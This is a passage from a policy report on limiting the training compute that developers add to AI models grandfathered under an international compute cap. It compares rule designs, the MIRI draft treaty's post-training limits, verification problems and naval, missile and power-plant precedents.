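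Cloud companies can supply evidence independent of the developer. For billing and maintenance, they already record how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. The number of chips, their speed and the rental time give an upper limit on the customer's computation. Determining how much of that computation was training requires more detailed data. This evidence is much less independent when the developer owns the data centre or belongs to the same company as the cloud provider.

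Test scores are less helpful. In principle, a regulator can use a model's scores to estimate the pretraining compute that would normally produce them, and investigate any model that does unusually well. But the regulator can't tell from scores alone whether a grandfathered model's sudden improvement came from 10^26 FLOP of undeclared training or from a small amount of well-chosen RL.

Inspectors can check whether a model has changed more easily than they can measure the computation used to change it. If they recorded a digital fingerprint of the model file at the cutoff, they could compare it with the fingerprint of the file the company runs today. A different fingerprint would give them reason to ask what had changed, although compressing a model to make it cheaper to run also changes the file. The fingerprints would not show how much computation the change required.

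A regulator also has to be able to enforce a cap before the developer exceeds it. Developers usually know the total computation for a planned pretraining run at least several days before it starts, when they commit the chips. They may not know the total for continued training in advance, since they can extend it week by week. Erben and colleagues suggest that for open-ended training, developers should notify the regulator when they commit to a programme they expect to exceed the threshold. Under a cap, developers would need permission at that point, and inspectors would need a running total from then on.

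### Telling reinforcement learning from ordinary use

Pretraining occupies a large, tightly connected cluster for months and consists mostly of parameter updates. RL alternates between parameter updates and text generation (rollouts). Rollouts can look much like normal service to customers, because in both cases the model receives a request and writes an answer. They differ in the company's purpose for keeping the answer, which a chip's activity record does not show.

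Erben and colleagues point out that chip usage data gives only a combined figure when several processes run on one chip, so an inspector can't use it to tell how much of the work was training. They recommend avoiding exceptions for particular techniques, because a definition with many exceptions would force developers to run counted and uncounted work on separate hardware.

Rollouts are easy to overlook because ordinary use generates so many tokens. Suppose Large writes 10 trillion tokens a day for its customers, which takes 4×10^25 FLOP. If a regulator counted all generation as training, this use alone would exhaust an allowance of 10^26 FLOP in two and a half days. If the developer trains on every rollout, the same allowance covers about 6 trillion rollout tokens, which is about 15 hours of Large's output for customers. Spread over several months, that extra generation would be hard to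 notice.

Sometimes a customer's session is a rollout, as when Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions. The answers depend on the model's current state and contribute to its updates, so the computation counts as training under Erben and colleagues' test. But Cursor would have generated those answers for its customers anyway. If a cap counts them, a popular product uses up its allowance faster than an unpopular one whose model learns the same amount. Excluding them gives companies a reason to describe rollouts as customer service.

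Inspectors can more usefully look for parameter updates, which are not part of ordinary service and need hardware that an inspector can ask a company to keep separate. In RL, the developer also has to move rollouts to the chips that perform the updates and send the changed parameters back to the chips that generate text. Regular traffic of this kind would be evidence of RL, though a company that releases improved versions several times a day has an innocent explanation for some of it.

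A regulator could measure the computation used for updates and estimate the rest. In the earlier calculation, updates fall from 75% to 23% of a step's computation if the software skips nine tenths of the problems, so the true total is more than four times the measured amount. The regulator could assume that multiple unless the developer produced records that supported a lower one. Even that multiple might be too low for methods that search extensively before each update, as AlphaGo Zero did.

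### Clusters too small to register

All these checks apply to hardware that inspectors know about. The draft agreement from MIRI would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so the question is how much training someone could do on an unregistered cluster of that size. MIRI's figure of 730 days for 10^24 FLOP assumes that the chips always run at peak speed. Together they then perform 1.584×10^16 operations per second. The draft's separate limit for post-training is 10^23 FLOP, and reaching it would take

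10^23 ÷ (1.584×10^16) ≈ 6.3×10^6 seconds, or about 73 days

Real training runs below peak speed, so the same work takes about six months at 40% of peak and two years at the 10% assumed earlier for RL. The calculation assumes 16-bit numbers, and switching to less precise 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the peak speed, which can shorten these times. A small group could therefore do a substantial amount of post-training on hardware below the registration limit, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably. An addition of 10^26 FLOP is easier to police, because it would take a thousand times as long on such a cluster.

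Someone could also train one model on many small clusters connected over the internet. The draft already forbade this by treating chips that work together as a single cluster, but an inspector who found one small site might not be able to prove it was part of a network. In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a new definition, under which a cluster must be registered if it exceeds either the computing power of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes.

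MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model in this way and multiplies the number of sites needed by five, because each site can hold fewer chips without registration. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates published experiments to networks larger than anyone has tried. MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Inspectors would then have other ways to find it, including reports from staff, gaps in the initial chip inventory and searches of suspicious premises.

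## Rules for limiting compute added after the cutoff

Drafters can limit the compute a developer adds to a grandfathered model in at least six ways. Depending on which they choose, the same model could be allowed no further training or an unlimited amount.

### Six rules and what they allow

Under a full exemption, developers may train any model that existed at the cutoff as much as they like. A per-run limit restricts the size of each further training run but not the number of runs. A cap on cumulative compute limits a model's total training compute, from before and after the cutoff, to the maximum for new models. A fixed cumulative allowance sets the same limit for every grandfathered model on the total compute added after the cutoff. A proportional allowance limits the added compute to a fraction of the model's original training compute. A freeze permits no further training.

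The table shows how much compute each rule would let developers add to the three hypothetical models under a cap of 10^26 FLOP. It uses 10^25 FLOP for both the limit per run and the fixed allowance, and one third for the proportional allowance.

| Rule | Small (10^24 FLOP) | Middle (5×10^25 FLOP) | Large (5×10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Limit per run | 10^25 per run, no limit in total | 10^25 per run, no limit in total | 10^25 per run, no limit in total |
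| Cap on cumulative compute | 9.9×10^25 | 5×10^25 | 0 |
| Fixed cumulative allowance | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Proportional allowance | 3.3×10^23 | 1.7×10^25 | 1.7×10^26 |
| Freeze | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proportional allowance would let Large's developer use a third of the model's original compute on updates, or about 1.7×10^26 FLOP. That is more than anyone else may use to build a complete model. Small's developer would get an allowance 500 times smaller.

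A full exemption could defeat the cap. A developer could take Small, enlarge the network and train it with 10^27 FLOP, of which the original training would account for only 0.1%. The result would effectively be a new model. If Small had open weights, anyone with a copy could do the same. Limiting the exemption to the original developer would prevent others from using it this way, but the original developer still could.

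For Small and Middle, the stricter rules achieve little. If a freeze stopped Small's developer from adding to the model, the developer could train a new one with the full 10^26 FLOP. There is no reason to treat a model below the cap worse than its replacement, so a drafter could give each model whichever is larger, the unused part of the cap or a small fixed allowance:

allowance = max(cap − compute at the cutoff, fixed allowance)

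With a fixed allowance of 10^25 FLOP, Small could add 9.9×10^25 FLOP, Middle 5×10^25 and Large 10^25. The choice of rule therefore matters mainly for models near or above the cap. For models above it, a cap on cumulative compute has the same effect as a freeze.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements. Only the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, appears to set a strict limit on post-training. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report it beforehand and get approval.

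The Agreement defines post-training as a run that comes after a model's pretraining, and extends the term to "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". Without this extension, the developer of an old model could train it on another trillion tokens of general text, call this the rest of its pretraining and claim the higher limit for pretraining.

The current draft has the same limits as MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which appeared in May, and an earlier treaty text, published as *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The approval procedure has become stricter. In the earlier text, a developer could treat 30 days of silence from the international authority as approval, unless the authority had asked for more time. In the current draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve the run in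 writing, and they must be able to see the training data and the code.

The stated reason for a separate limit on old models is that governments can still prevent large modifications to open-weight models, even though they cannot stop people from using them. That reason does not determine how high the limit should be, and MIRI does not derive the 10^23 FLOP figure in its explanation of the thresholds.

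The limit is roughly the compute used to turn DeepSeek-V3 into DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the first open models to reason at length. Scher and colleagues put V3's training at 3×10^24 FLOP. If RL took 1.5% to 3.75% of that, the range discussed earlier, it used 4.5×10^22 to 1.1×10^23 FLOP. A single lawful run could therefore change a model of V3's size considerably. On Large, a run with the same compute would cover only about 6 billion rollout tokens, or 125,000 rollouts of 50,000 tokens each.

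### Repeated runs

The training limits in Article IV apply to each run, so under a literal reading a developer could post-train the same model ten times, using 10^23 FLOP each time. Together, the ten runs would use as much compute as the largest lawful run for a new model, and the developer could then do more runs.

A regulator would have some grounds for adding together the compute used in successive updates to a model. Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process" that optimises a model's parameters, and their examples include large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains a model many times with different settings. If such a search counts as one run, a planned series of updates to one model might too. This argument would be weaker for updates made months apart on different tasks.

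The approval requirement is a better safeguard for large runs. Either inspector may refuse a run or demand changes, so they could turn down a third run on a model because of the previous two. They could also ask for copies of the model during training, and the coalition's technical body could pause the run if it found worrying abilities. But Article IV does not require anyone to keep a running total of the compute added to a model, and it sets no total at which inspectors should refuse a run, so the outcome would depend on who was inspecting.

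Developers need no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. A developer who updated a model every month with 9×10^21 FLOP would add 1.1×10^23 FLOP in a year, exceeding the post-training limit without filing a report. Sixteen H100s could complete each update in about a week at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about four minutes per 10^22 FLOP, so it could finish a hundred runs just under the threshold in seven hours. An inspector who saw this would presumably treat it as one run, but the developer could cite the rule's wording to disagree.

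The draft's list of permitted techniques does not limit how much compute a developer can add after the cutoff. The list is meant to keep new algorithms out of large-scale training, and only runs above 10^22 FLOP have to follow it. Even above that threshold, a developer can apply an approved RL method to one batch of tasks after another and still comply.

As a general fallback, Article I commits parties not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A government could invoke this commitment against an obvious attempt to split a forbidden training run into smaller ones, but would struggle to show that another modest update violates it.

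Scher and colleagues anticipated that people might split up hardware. Under Article V, unmonitored chips may not be "rotated among sites to defeat monitoring". An equivalent provision for training could require the coalition to add up all the post-training compute that a model and its ancestors have received since the agreement took effect, and to apply the limit to that total instead of to each run. The limit might then need to rise, since a developer who used 10^22 FLOP a month would reach a limit of 10^23 FLOP in ten months.

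### The 15% rule

Other proposals and laws set thresholds above which later training triggers duties. These thresholds do not cap training, but a drafter might still borrow the figures, so their origins matter.

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their rule for the 2023 US executive order, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. Their rule would count later training only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the model, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Splitting later training into small runs would therefore not help a developer keep it from being counted, though it might under the MIRI draft.

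The rule is meant to spare regulators from tracking routine fine-tuning, which typically uses less than 1% of the pretraining compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Adding 15% to the compute of a model at the 10^26 threshold would cost an estimated $15 million or so, so the rule would affect only large organisations.

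The figure of 15% comes from a calculation about pretraining loss. Using data from DeepMind's 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the loss varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to the amount of training. They therefore need a fall of about 2% to be 95% certain that a model has improved. They assume that loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.15. The compute has to grow by a factor of

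0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.15, the same 2% fall would take 50% more compute. The Chinchilla experiments also compared models whose networks grew along with their data, whereas further training usually leaves the network the same size. Liew and Kato estimate that the data-dependent part of the loss falls by about 6% per doubling, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.09. At that rate, a 2% fall in that part alone would take 25% more compute. The 15% rule may therefore count some ordinary continued pretraining that makes no detectable difference.

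For RL, the error is in the opposite direction and much larger. The calculation measures how well a model predicts text, and RL can greatly improve a model's success at tasks without improving its predictions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used less than 4% of the pretraining compute, so the rule would have ignored it. The rule would also have ignored the RL with which Cheng and colleagues more than doubled their model's success rate on BoxNet. MIRI objects more generally that a change in loss means nothing until someone links it to what a model can do.

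Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions of this kind. They cite a training method called UL2R that drastically improved performance on various tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. Their chart of three model families also shows clear gains in test scores from fine-tuning that used less than 10% of pretraining compute. They defend the rule by arguing that fine-tuning rarely creates new general capabilities and mostly refines existing ones. This argument is a poor basis for a cap meant to prevent dangerous abilities, though it may be a sensible one for deciding who must file reports, because a single narrow ability, such as breaking into computer networks, may be dangerous on its own.

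### One third in Europe and 3×10^25 in California

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act use a higher fraction, one third of the original training compute. A company that uses more than this to modify another company's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider itself, with a provider's legal duties. The test allocates responsibility between the two companies and does not prohibit either from training the model.

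California's SB 1047 would have limited fine-tuning by a fixed amount of computation. Fine-tuning a covered model, one already past the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. With less computation, the result would have counted as a derivative of the original. The provision apparently would not have covered fine-tuning of models that started below 10^26 operations, so Middle's developer could have added any amount of computation without triggering it.

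| Test | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% | 1.5×10^23 | 7.5×10^24 | 7.5×10^25 |
| European Commission, one third | 3.3×10^23 | 1.7×10^25 | 1.7×10^26 |
| SB 1047, fixed amount | Not applicable | Not applicable | 3×10^25 |

The table gives the FLOP at which each test would take effect, leaving aside the cost condition in SB 1047. If a drafter turned the 15% test into an allowance, Large's developer could add compute equal to three quarters of the cap for a new model. The fixed threshold in SB 1047 is only 6% of Large's original compute, and the percentage would be lower for larger base models.

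In real cases, the fractional tests mostly separate heavy retraining, such as Cursor's for Composer 2, from everything else, including the RL that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Regulators also have little way of knowing when a developer crosses one of these thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the rules in three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on self-reported figures from developers. None has an independent technical way to check whether someone has used fine-tuning or distillation to avoid a threshold.

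### When each result becomes a new base

An allowance that depends on the size of the original model requires a definition of the original. Suppose a developer adds 15% to a model and releases the result under a new name. If the regulator treats this version as the original for the next round, the next 15% will be larger. After n rounds at a fraction p, the total is

C_n = C_0 × (1 + p)^n

where C_0 is the training compute at the cutoff. Five rounds of 15% double the total, and eight rounds of one third multiply it by ten. For Large, this gives:

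| Rounds completed | Total at 15% per round | Total at one third per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 |
| 1 | 5.8×10^26 | 6.7×10^26 |
| 3 | 7.6×10^26 | 1.2×10^27 |
| 5 | 1.0×10^27 | 2.1×10^27 |
| 8 | 1.5×10^27 | 5.0×10^27 |

In the eighth round at one third, Large's developer would add 1.2×10^27 FLOP, twelve times the cap for a new model. After eight rounds, Middle would reach 5×10^26 FLOP, as much training compute as Large had at the cutoff, although nobody could lawfully train such a model from scratch.

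Several companies could produce the same effect without planning to. If eight of them modified a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute of the version it received, the last version would have about eight times the original compute, even though no company had exceeded the one-third threshold.

A drafter can prevent compounding by setting the limit as a fraction of the model's compute at the cutoff and applying it to the total compute added since then. A third of Large's compute would still be 1.7×10^26 FLOP, but its developer could add that amount only once. Pistillo and Villalobos' phrase "in the aggregate" suggests this approach, but their rule would also need a fixed date for measuring the base.

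Copies also complicate the limit. If every copy of Large had its own allowance of 10^25 FLOP, its developer could make ten copies, train each on a different subject and combine them. But if all copies shared one allowance, nobody could train an open-weight model further once any of its thousands of users had used up the total. A workable compromise is to count along each line of descent. Each version would have a running total of the computation that it and its ancestors received after the cutoff, and a developer who merged several versions would have to add their totals, counting any shared ancestor once. Unrelated developers who trained separate copies would not use up each other's allowance, while the ten merged copies would count as 10^26 FLOP, ten times the limit.

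### How much room repairs need

People who favour some allowance usually want it for modest changes. A developer may want to fix a flaw that lets users extract dangerous instructions, train the model to refuse a new kind of misuse, teach it about recent events or adapt it for use in a hospital. The amount of compute such work takes is a rough guide to how large the allowance should be.

Repairing Large by fine-tuning would take 5×10^22 FLOP if it used 0.01% of the model's original compute, and 5×10^24 if it used 1%. Updating Large with 100 billion tokens of recent text would take 1.2×10^24. An allowance of 10^25 FLOP would cover 200 of the smaller repairs, two of the larger ones, or eight updates. The MIRI limit of 10^23 FLOP would cover two of the smaller repairs, but a single update would take 12 times the limit. A proportional allowance of 1.7×10^26 FLOP is far more than maintenance appears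 to require.

To meet unusual needs, Scher and colleagues would let the coalition's technical body make exceptions for particular activities. Their examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The United States or China could veto an exception, whereas the earlier text required a two-thirds vote of the executive council. An exception could permit a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP. The examples don't include training a general model to behave more safely, but the body's head could approve it as another activity "deemed safe".

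Exceptions for safety are a problem because developers use the same methods to make models safer and more capable. Pistillo and Villalobos write that fine-tuning can align a model with people's preferences and can also draw out abilities the model already has. A developer that sincerely wants a safer model might train it to follow instructions more reliably and also make it more useful to criminals. If exceptions had no compute limit, every developer would have a reason to describe its training as safety work. A regulator could instead set a limit for each exception, approve the data beforehand and test the model for other improvements afterwards.

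### The case for a freeze

A freeze avoids these arguments over purpose. It is also the easiest rule to verify for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because an inspector could check the file's digital fingerprint instead of estimating FLOP. The developer could still respond to bad behaviour by filtering requests and answers, changing the instructions that accompany each request, restricting who may use the model or withdrawing it. Scher and colleagues' definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and other methods that leave the parameters unchanged.

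These tools may not be enough, because a filter can miss a dangerous request that a better-trained model would refuse, and a model without recent knowledge gradually becomes less useful. A freeze would then give users a reason to move to newer models or to secretly modified copies of old ones. Moving to newer models may be acceptable if they are below the cap.

Open-weight models make a complete freeze impractical. Anyone with a few chips can fine-tune a downloaded model, and people have made tens of thousands of Llama variants. A government could ban all such changes but could detect only the larger ones, so in practice the rule would have to allow training below some small threshold. MIRI chose 10^22 FLOP as its monitoring threshold partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident.

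The right rule also depends on what the cap is for. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, and it accepts that AI probably becomes unacceptably dangerous somewhat above the level of the best existing models. On that view, a small improvement to an old model is tolerable. MIRI notes that someone worried about job losses might want to stop AI from advancing at all, because even marginal improvements could have a big effect. A freeze makes more sense for that purpose. MIRI's post-training allowance is in slight tension with its recommendation to keep capabilities below the current frontier as a precaution. Its limits do this for new models, but the allowance also applies to the models at the frontier.

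*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) uses a stricter criterion, counting a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to develop a system that would, or be modified to do either. By this definition, whether a model is safe to grandfather depends on how much added compute is allowed. If 10^25 FLOP of RL could turn Large into a system that automates AI research, Large's developer should not be allowed that much. If a much smaller amount would be enough, governments should also control the use of the existing model.

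Setting the allowance too high would be harder to correct than setting it too low, because the extra compute may already have produced a dangerous model. Barnett argues that a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of such a model, because software is easy to copy and the weights of the biggest open models take up only about a terabyte.

Together, these considerations favour a freeze or a very small fixed allowance for models above the cap, with larger repairs allowed only by permission. They do not support an allowance that grows with model size. Bigger models take more compute to retrain, but ordinary repairs to Large use only a few per cent of a third of its original compute, and further improvement matters most in bigger models.

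### Algorithmic progress

A fixed allowance permits larger gains in ability as researchers find ways to get more from each FLOP. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. For each end of that range, the table shows how much compute at the cutoff date's efficiency would match an allowance of 10^25 FLOP, and how far a regulator would have to lower the allowance to offset the efficiency gains.

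| Years after the cutoff | Value at 3 times a year | Value at 60 times a year | Allowance of constant value at 3 times a year | Allowance of constant value at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3×10^25 | 6×10^26 | 3.3×10^24 | 1.7×10^23 |
| 2 | 9×10^25 | 3.6×10^28 | 1.1×10^24 | 2.8×10^21 |

The allowance would be worth as much as the whole original cap after a little over two years at the slower rate, or less than seven months at the faster one. The estimates mainly describe training new models, and Epoch AI's objection about old designs suggests that an old model may be unable to use some of the improvements. Nobody has measured the rate for post-training an old model, so a drafter cannot assume that either figure applies.

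The cap on new models and the allowance for grandfathered ones would also have to change together. Barnett points out that governments must lower the threshold for new models once developers can make a dangerous model below it. If they lowered a cap of 10^26 FLOP ninefold over two years, a new model could use only 1.1×10^25 FLOP. Large's developer could still add nearly that much under an unchanged allowance. Each reduction would create more grandfathered models, because some models trained lawfully under the old cap would exceed the new one. A treaty would need to specify whether these models kept the allowance from the first cutoff or received a new one.

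The MIRI draft lets the coalition's technical body change both the limit for new runs and the limit for post-training. In an emergency, the body's head can change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. A drafter who expected steady algorithmic progress could instead write a schedule into the rule, such as an allowance that falls by two thirds every year. An annual allowance that expired if unused would also stop developers from saving FLOP until better algorithms arrived.

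Lowering the allowance works only while inspectors can detect violations. At sixtyfold progress, the constant-value allowance after two years would be 2.8×10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in about two days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less compute, inspectors will first lose the ability to find hidden hardware. Satellites can reliably identify facilities with about 10,000 H100s or more but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of known facilities to hold up better, because inspectors can check each chip there whatever the limit is.

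Fast progress would therefore defeat any allowance unless governments also slowed research on algorithms. A cap on training probably wouldn't do that by itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations, estimates how much computation each took to develop and counts how many would have fit under various caps. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The MIRI draft's research restrictions and list of permitted techniques are meant to solve this problem. If they worked, 10^23 FLOP of approved post-training would produce roughly the same improvement each year. Unapproved methods could still improve runs below 10^22 FLOP, which are not inspected.

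### Adding tests of ability

Because the capability gained per FLOP changes, a regulator might prefer to test what the model can do. Scher and colleagues allow their technical body to test new models and use the results to update the limits. The case for testing is stronger with a grandfathered model than with a new one, because inspectors can record its performance at the cutoff and look for changes. They could release an allowance of 10^25 FLOP in ten equal instalments and repeat the tests before each one. A large gain from the first 10^24 FLOP would be a warning that the remaining nine would add more capability than the drafters had expected.

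Safety tests cannot replace the compute limit. MIRI warns that current methods often fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and that test results may not match behavior in real use. The RL experiments also show that a model that fails a dangerous task nearly every time may succeed often after a short training run. A failed safety test should therefore stop a developer from using the rest of its compute allowance, but a pass should not increase that allowance.

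## How earlier regimes limited upgrades to exempted ships, missiles and power plants

Governments have faced the same drafting problem with older technologies. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a fixed allowance for rebuilding battleships, the SALT II treaty of 1979 limited changes to nuclear missiles by percentage, and the US Clean Air Act left officials and judges to decide when an owner had modified a power plant. All three led to disputes over what the limit covered or how to measure it.

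### A fixed allowance for battleships

After the First World War, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop competing to build battleships and battlecruisers, known as capital ships. Their treaty named the ships each country could keep and limited new ones to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. His Majesty's Stationery Office published the official British text as *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

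A navy could rebuild a retained ship only to protect it against air and submarine attack. It could thicken the decks or add bulges, which are compartments along the hull that absorb the blast of a torpedo. These additions could increase the ship's weight by at most 3,000 tons. The treaty also barred changes to the side armour and to the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns, with exceptions for France, Italy and the British ship Renown.

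| Ship | Tons listed in the treaty | Tons with the full addition | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (United States) | 21,825 | 24,825 | 14% |
| Maryland (United States) | 32,600 | 35,600 | 9% |
| Hood (British Empire) | 41,200 | 44,200 | 7% |

Hood is the closest counterpart to Large because it was already well over the limit for new ships. The fixed allowance of 3,000 tons gave it the smallest proportional increase. The allowance applied to each ship, apparently over its whole life, so a navy could not claim another 3,000 tons for a second rebuilding. Existing ships kept the tonnage ratings their own countries had given them, and those countries measured displacement differently, but this mattered less because the allowance covered only the added weight.

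The restriction on purpose was less precise. Deck armor that stops bombs also stops shells falling steeply from long range, so a navy could follow the rule and still improve a ship for fighting other battleships. Exceptions for safety training would pose the same problem under a compute cap.

Navies used the permission widely. In the 1920s the United States added bulges and deck armour to its older battleships while converting coal-burning ships to oil. It also wanted to raise the maximum elevation of some main guns, which would increase their range without changing their calibre or number. The treaty was fairly clear about the size and number of guns but did not mention elevation. The British government objected that the change would break the treaty. American officials replied that a higher elevation did not alter the general type of mounting, and the navy later made the change on several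 ships.

The treaty required countries to tell one another about replacement ships, including their dimensions and the dates when work began and ended. It did not require this for rebuilt ships, but other navies could still find out about major work because a battleship in a dockyard is hard to hide.

A successor treaty in 1936 provisionally lowered the limit for new guns to 14 inches, leaving some existing ships with guns above it. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, navies that rebuilt these ships could not give them guns of a larger calibre than before. A compute treaty would likewise have to deal with models that exceeded its cap only because the cap had been lowered.

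### Five per cent for missiles

SALT II was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could deploy only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and it had to be a light one. Both could modernise their existing missiles, so the negotiators needed a test for when a modernised missile counted as a new type.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) counted a missile as new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5% from that of the ICBMs already flight-tested as of 1 May 1979. Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads, the equipment that aims and releases them, and any decoys. A different number of stages or a switch between solid and liquid fuel also made a missile new.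 The 5% limit applied to both increases and decreases, although a missile could be more than 5% lighter if it carried fewer warheads or decoys.

The treaty compared every version with the missiles of 1979, so increases could not compound. If each version had become the base for the next, five successive increases of 5% would have added 28%. The treaty also used a fixed baseline for missile silos, whose volume could grow by at most 32% from its "original" value. The negotiators defined this as the volume on 26 May 1972, or on the date a silo became operational if that was later. An owner could use the whole increase to make a silo 32% deeper or about 15% wider.

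Limiting several measurements also closed loopholes that limiting only one would have left. A missile 5% longer and 5% wider has about 16% more volume, but the limit on launch weight would stop its owner from filling all that space with fuel.

Other provisions dealt with spare lifting capacity. A country could deploy a missile with one small warhead, even though it could lift several, and add the others later. For certain single-warhead missiles, the treaty therefore required the warhead and its protective shell to make up at least half of the throw-weight. It also barred countries from putting more warheads on an existing type of missile than they had already tested on it. These rules limited how much a country could quickly upgrade a missile. An AI rule would have to set a similar limit if a short period of reinforcement learning could bring out a model's latent abilities.

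The test did not cover accuracy. If a country fitted a better guidance system without changing the missile's size or weight, it would still count as the old type, even if it had become much more effective against protected targets.

Measuring a 5% difference was difficult because the treaty gave neither side the right to inspect the other's missiles. Each relied on its own satellites, radar and interception of telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. Length and diameter are easier to judge from a distance than throw-weight, which analysts have to infer from the missile's flight. If they underestimated an old missile's throw-weight by 5% and overestimated a new version's by 5%, identical throw-weights would appear to differ by 11%. The treaty allowed a country to encrypt telemetry unless doing so impeded verification, so the two sides could disagree about when it did.

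The Soviet SS-25 exposed these weaknesses in the 1980s. The Soviet Union had declared the SS-24 as its one new type, and it described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, from the 1960s. The Reagan administration concluded that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than 5%, which would make it a forbidden second new type. It also argued that the warhead was too light to satisfy the 50% rule. Soviet officials rejected the American figures, including those for the SS-13, and the two governments had no agreed measurements of either missile. An AI treaty could avoid part of this problem if inspectors recorded each model's training compute at the cutoff.

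Neither country ratified SALT II. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation states that both honoured its terms until 1986, but this omits American accusations of Soviet violations, which President Reagan cited when he ended American observance that year. Each side could use the 5% rule to make specific complaints, but the rule could not settle them.

### Case-by-case judgement for power plants

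The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments set strict federal limits for new coal-fired boilers but exempted existing ones until their owners modified them. The exemption could save owners a lot of money, because the 1977 rules effectively required most large new boilers to have a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites an official estimate of $25 million to $150 million for installing one on a 100-megawatt boiler.

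The Clean Air Act defines a modification as "any physical change" or change in operation that increases a plant's emissions of a pollutant or adds a new one. In a brief in a Duke Energy case, the Department of Justice split this into two questions, first whether a project changes the plant and then whether the change raises emissions. Both questions led to years of litigation.

For the first step, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) excused routine maintenance, repair and replacement without defining "routine". Officials weighed the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of each project. In 1990 a federal appeals court largely upheld the EPA's refusal to treat a Wisconsin utility's replacement of major components in an ageing plant as routine. For smaller projects, owners often could not be sure in advance whether the work would count as routine. The Cato Institute's *New Source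 Review*, which is critical of the programme, describes officials settling cases through informal negotiation until 1994, when Carol Browner, the head of the EPA, began tightening enforcement. The government later sued many utilities over work they had considered routine.

The second step required a way to measure an increase. Industry groups argued that a project should count only if it raised a plant's maximum hourly rate of emissions. But a repaired boiler may break down less often, run for more hours and emit more each year at the same hourly rate. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the industry's reading in 2005. Under that reading, a project that raised a plant's annual emissions would not have counted as long as the hourly rate stayed the same. Similarly, a compute limit that applies only to each run would let a developer keep adding compute through further runs.

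### The 20% rule and its rejection

The EPA tried to replace case-by-case judgement with a percentage in 2003. In its petition to the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice's *EPA v. New York* lists three conditions under which a replacement would automatically count as routine:

- The new parts had to be identical to the old ones or serve the same purpose.
- The project could cost at most 20% of the current replacement value of the process unit, the main section of the plant that the parts belonged to.
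- The work could not change the unit's basic design or cause it to exceed a legal limit on its emissions or operation.

The EPA argued that uncertainty had led owners to put off useful replacements, install inferior parts or limit production. It said a clear rule would let them make plants safer and more efficient.

The percentage was based on cost, although the Act's purpose was to control pollution. A cheap part could return a failing boiler to full service and greatly increase its annual emissions. The three conditions also set no limit on the combined cost of separate projects, so five projects at 20% each could in principle add up to the cost of a whole new unit. Because the rule used the unit's current replacement value, the permitted cost would also rise with prices. A limit on later training as a share of a model's compute would have these last two weaknesses if regulators applied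 it to each run separately and updated the compute total it was based on.

New York and other states challenged the rule, and the appeals court suspended it in December 2003, before it took effect. The court struck it down in *New York v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Judge Rogers (2006) reasoned that Congress had written "any physical change", and the EPA agreed that replacing equipment is a physical change in the ordinary sense. The agency therefore could not excuse a replacement that increased emissions, whatever it cost. The court left the agency some discretion to overlook trivial increases. In 2007 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal.

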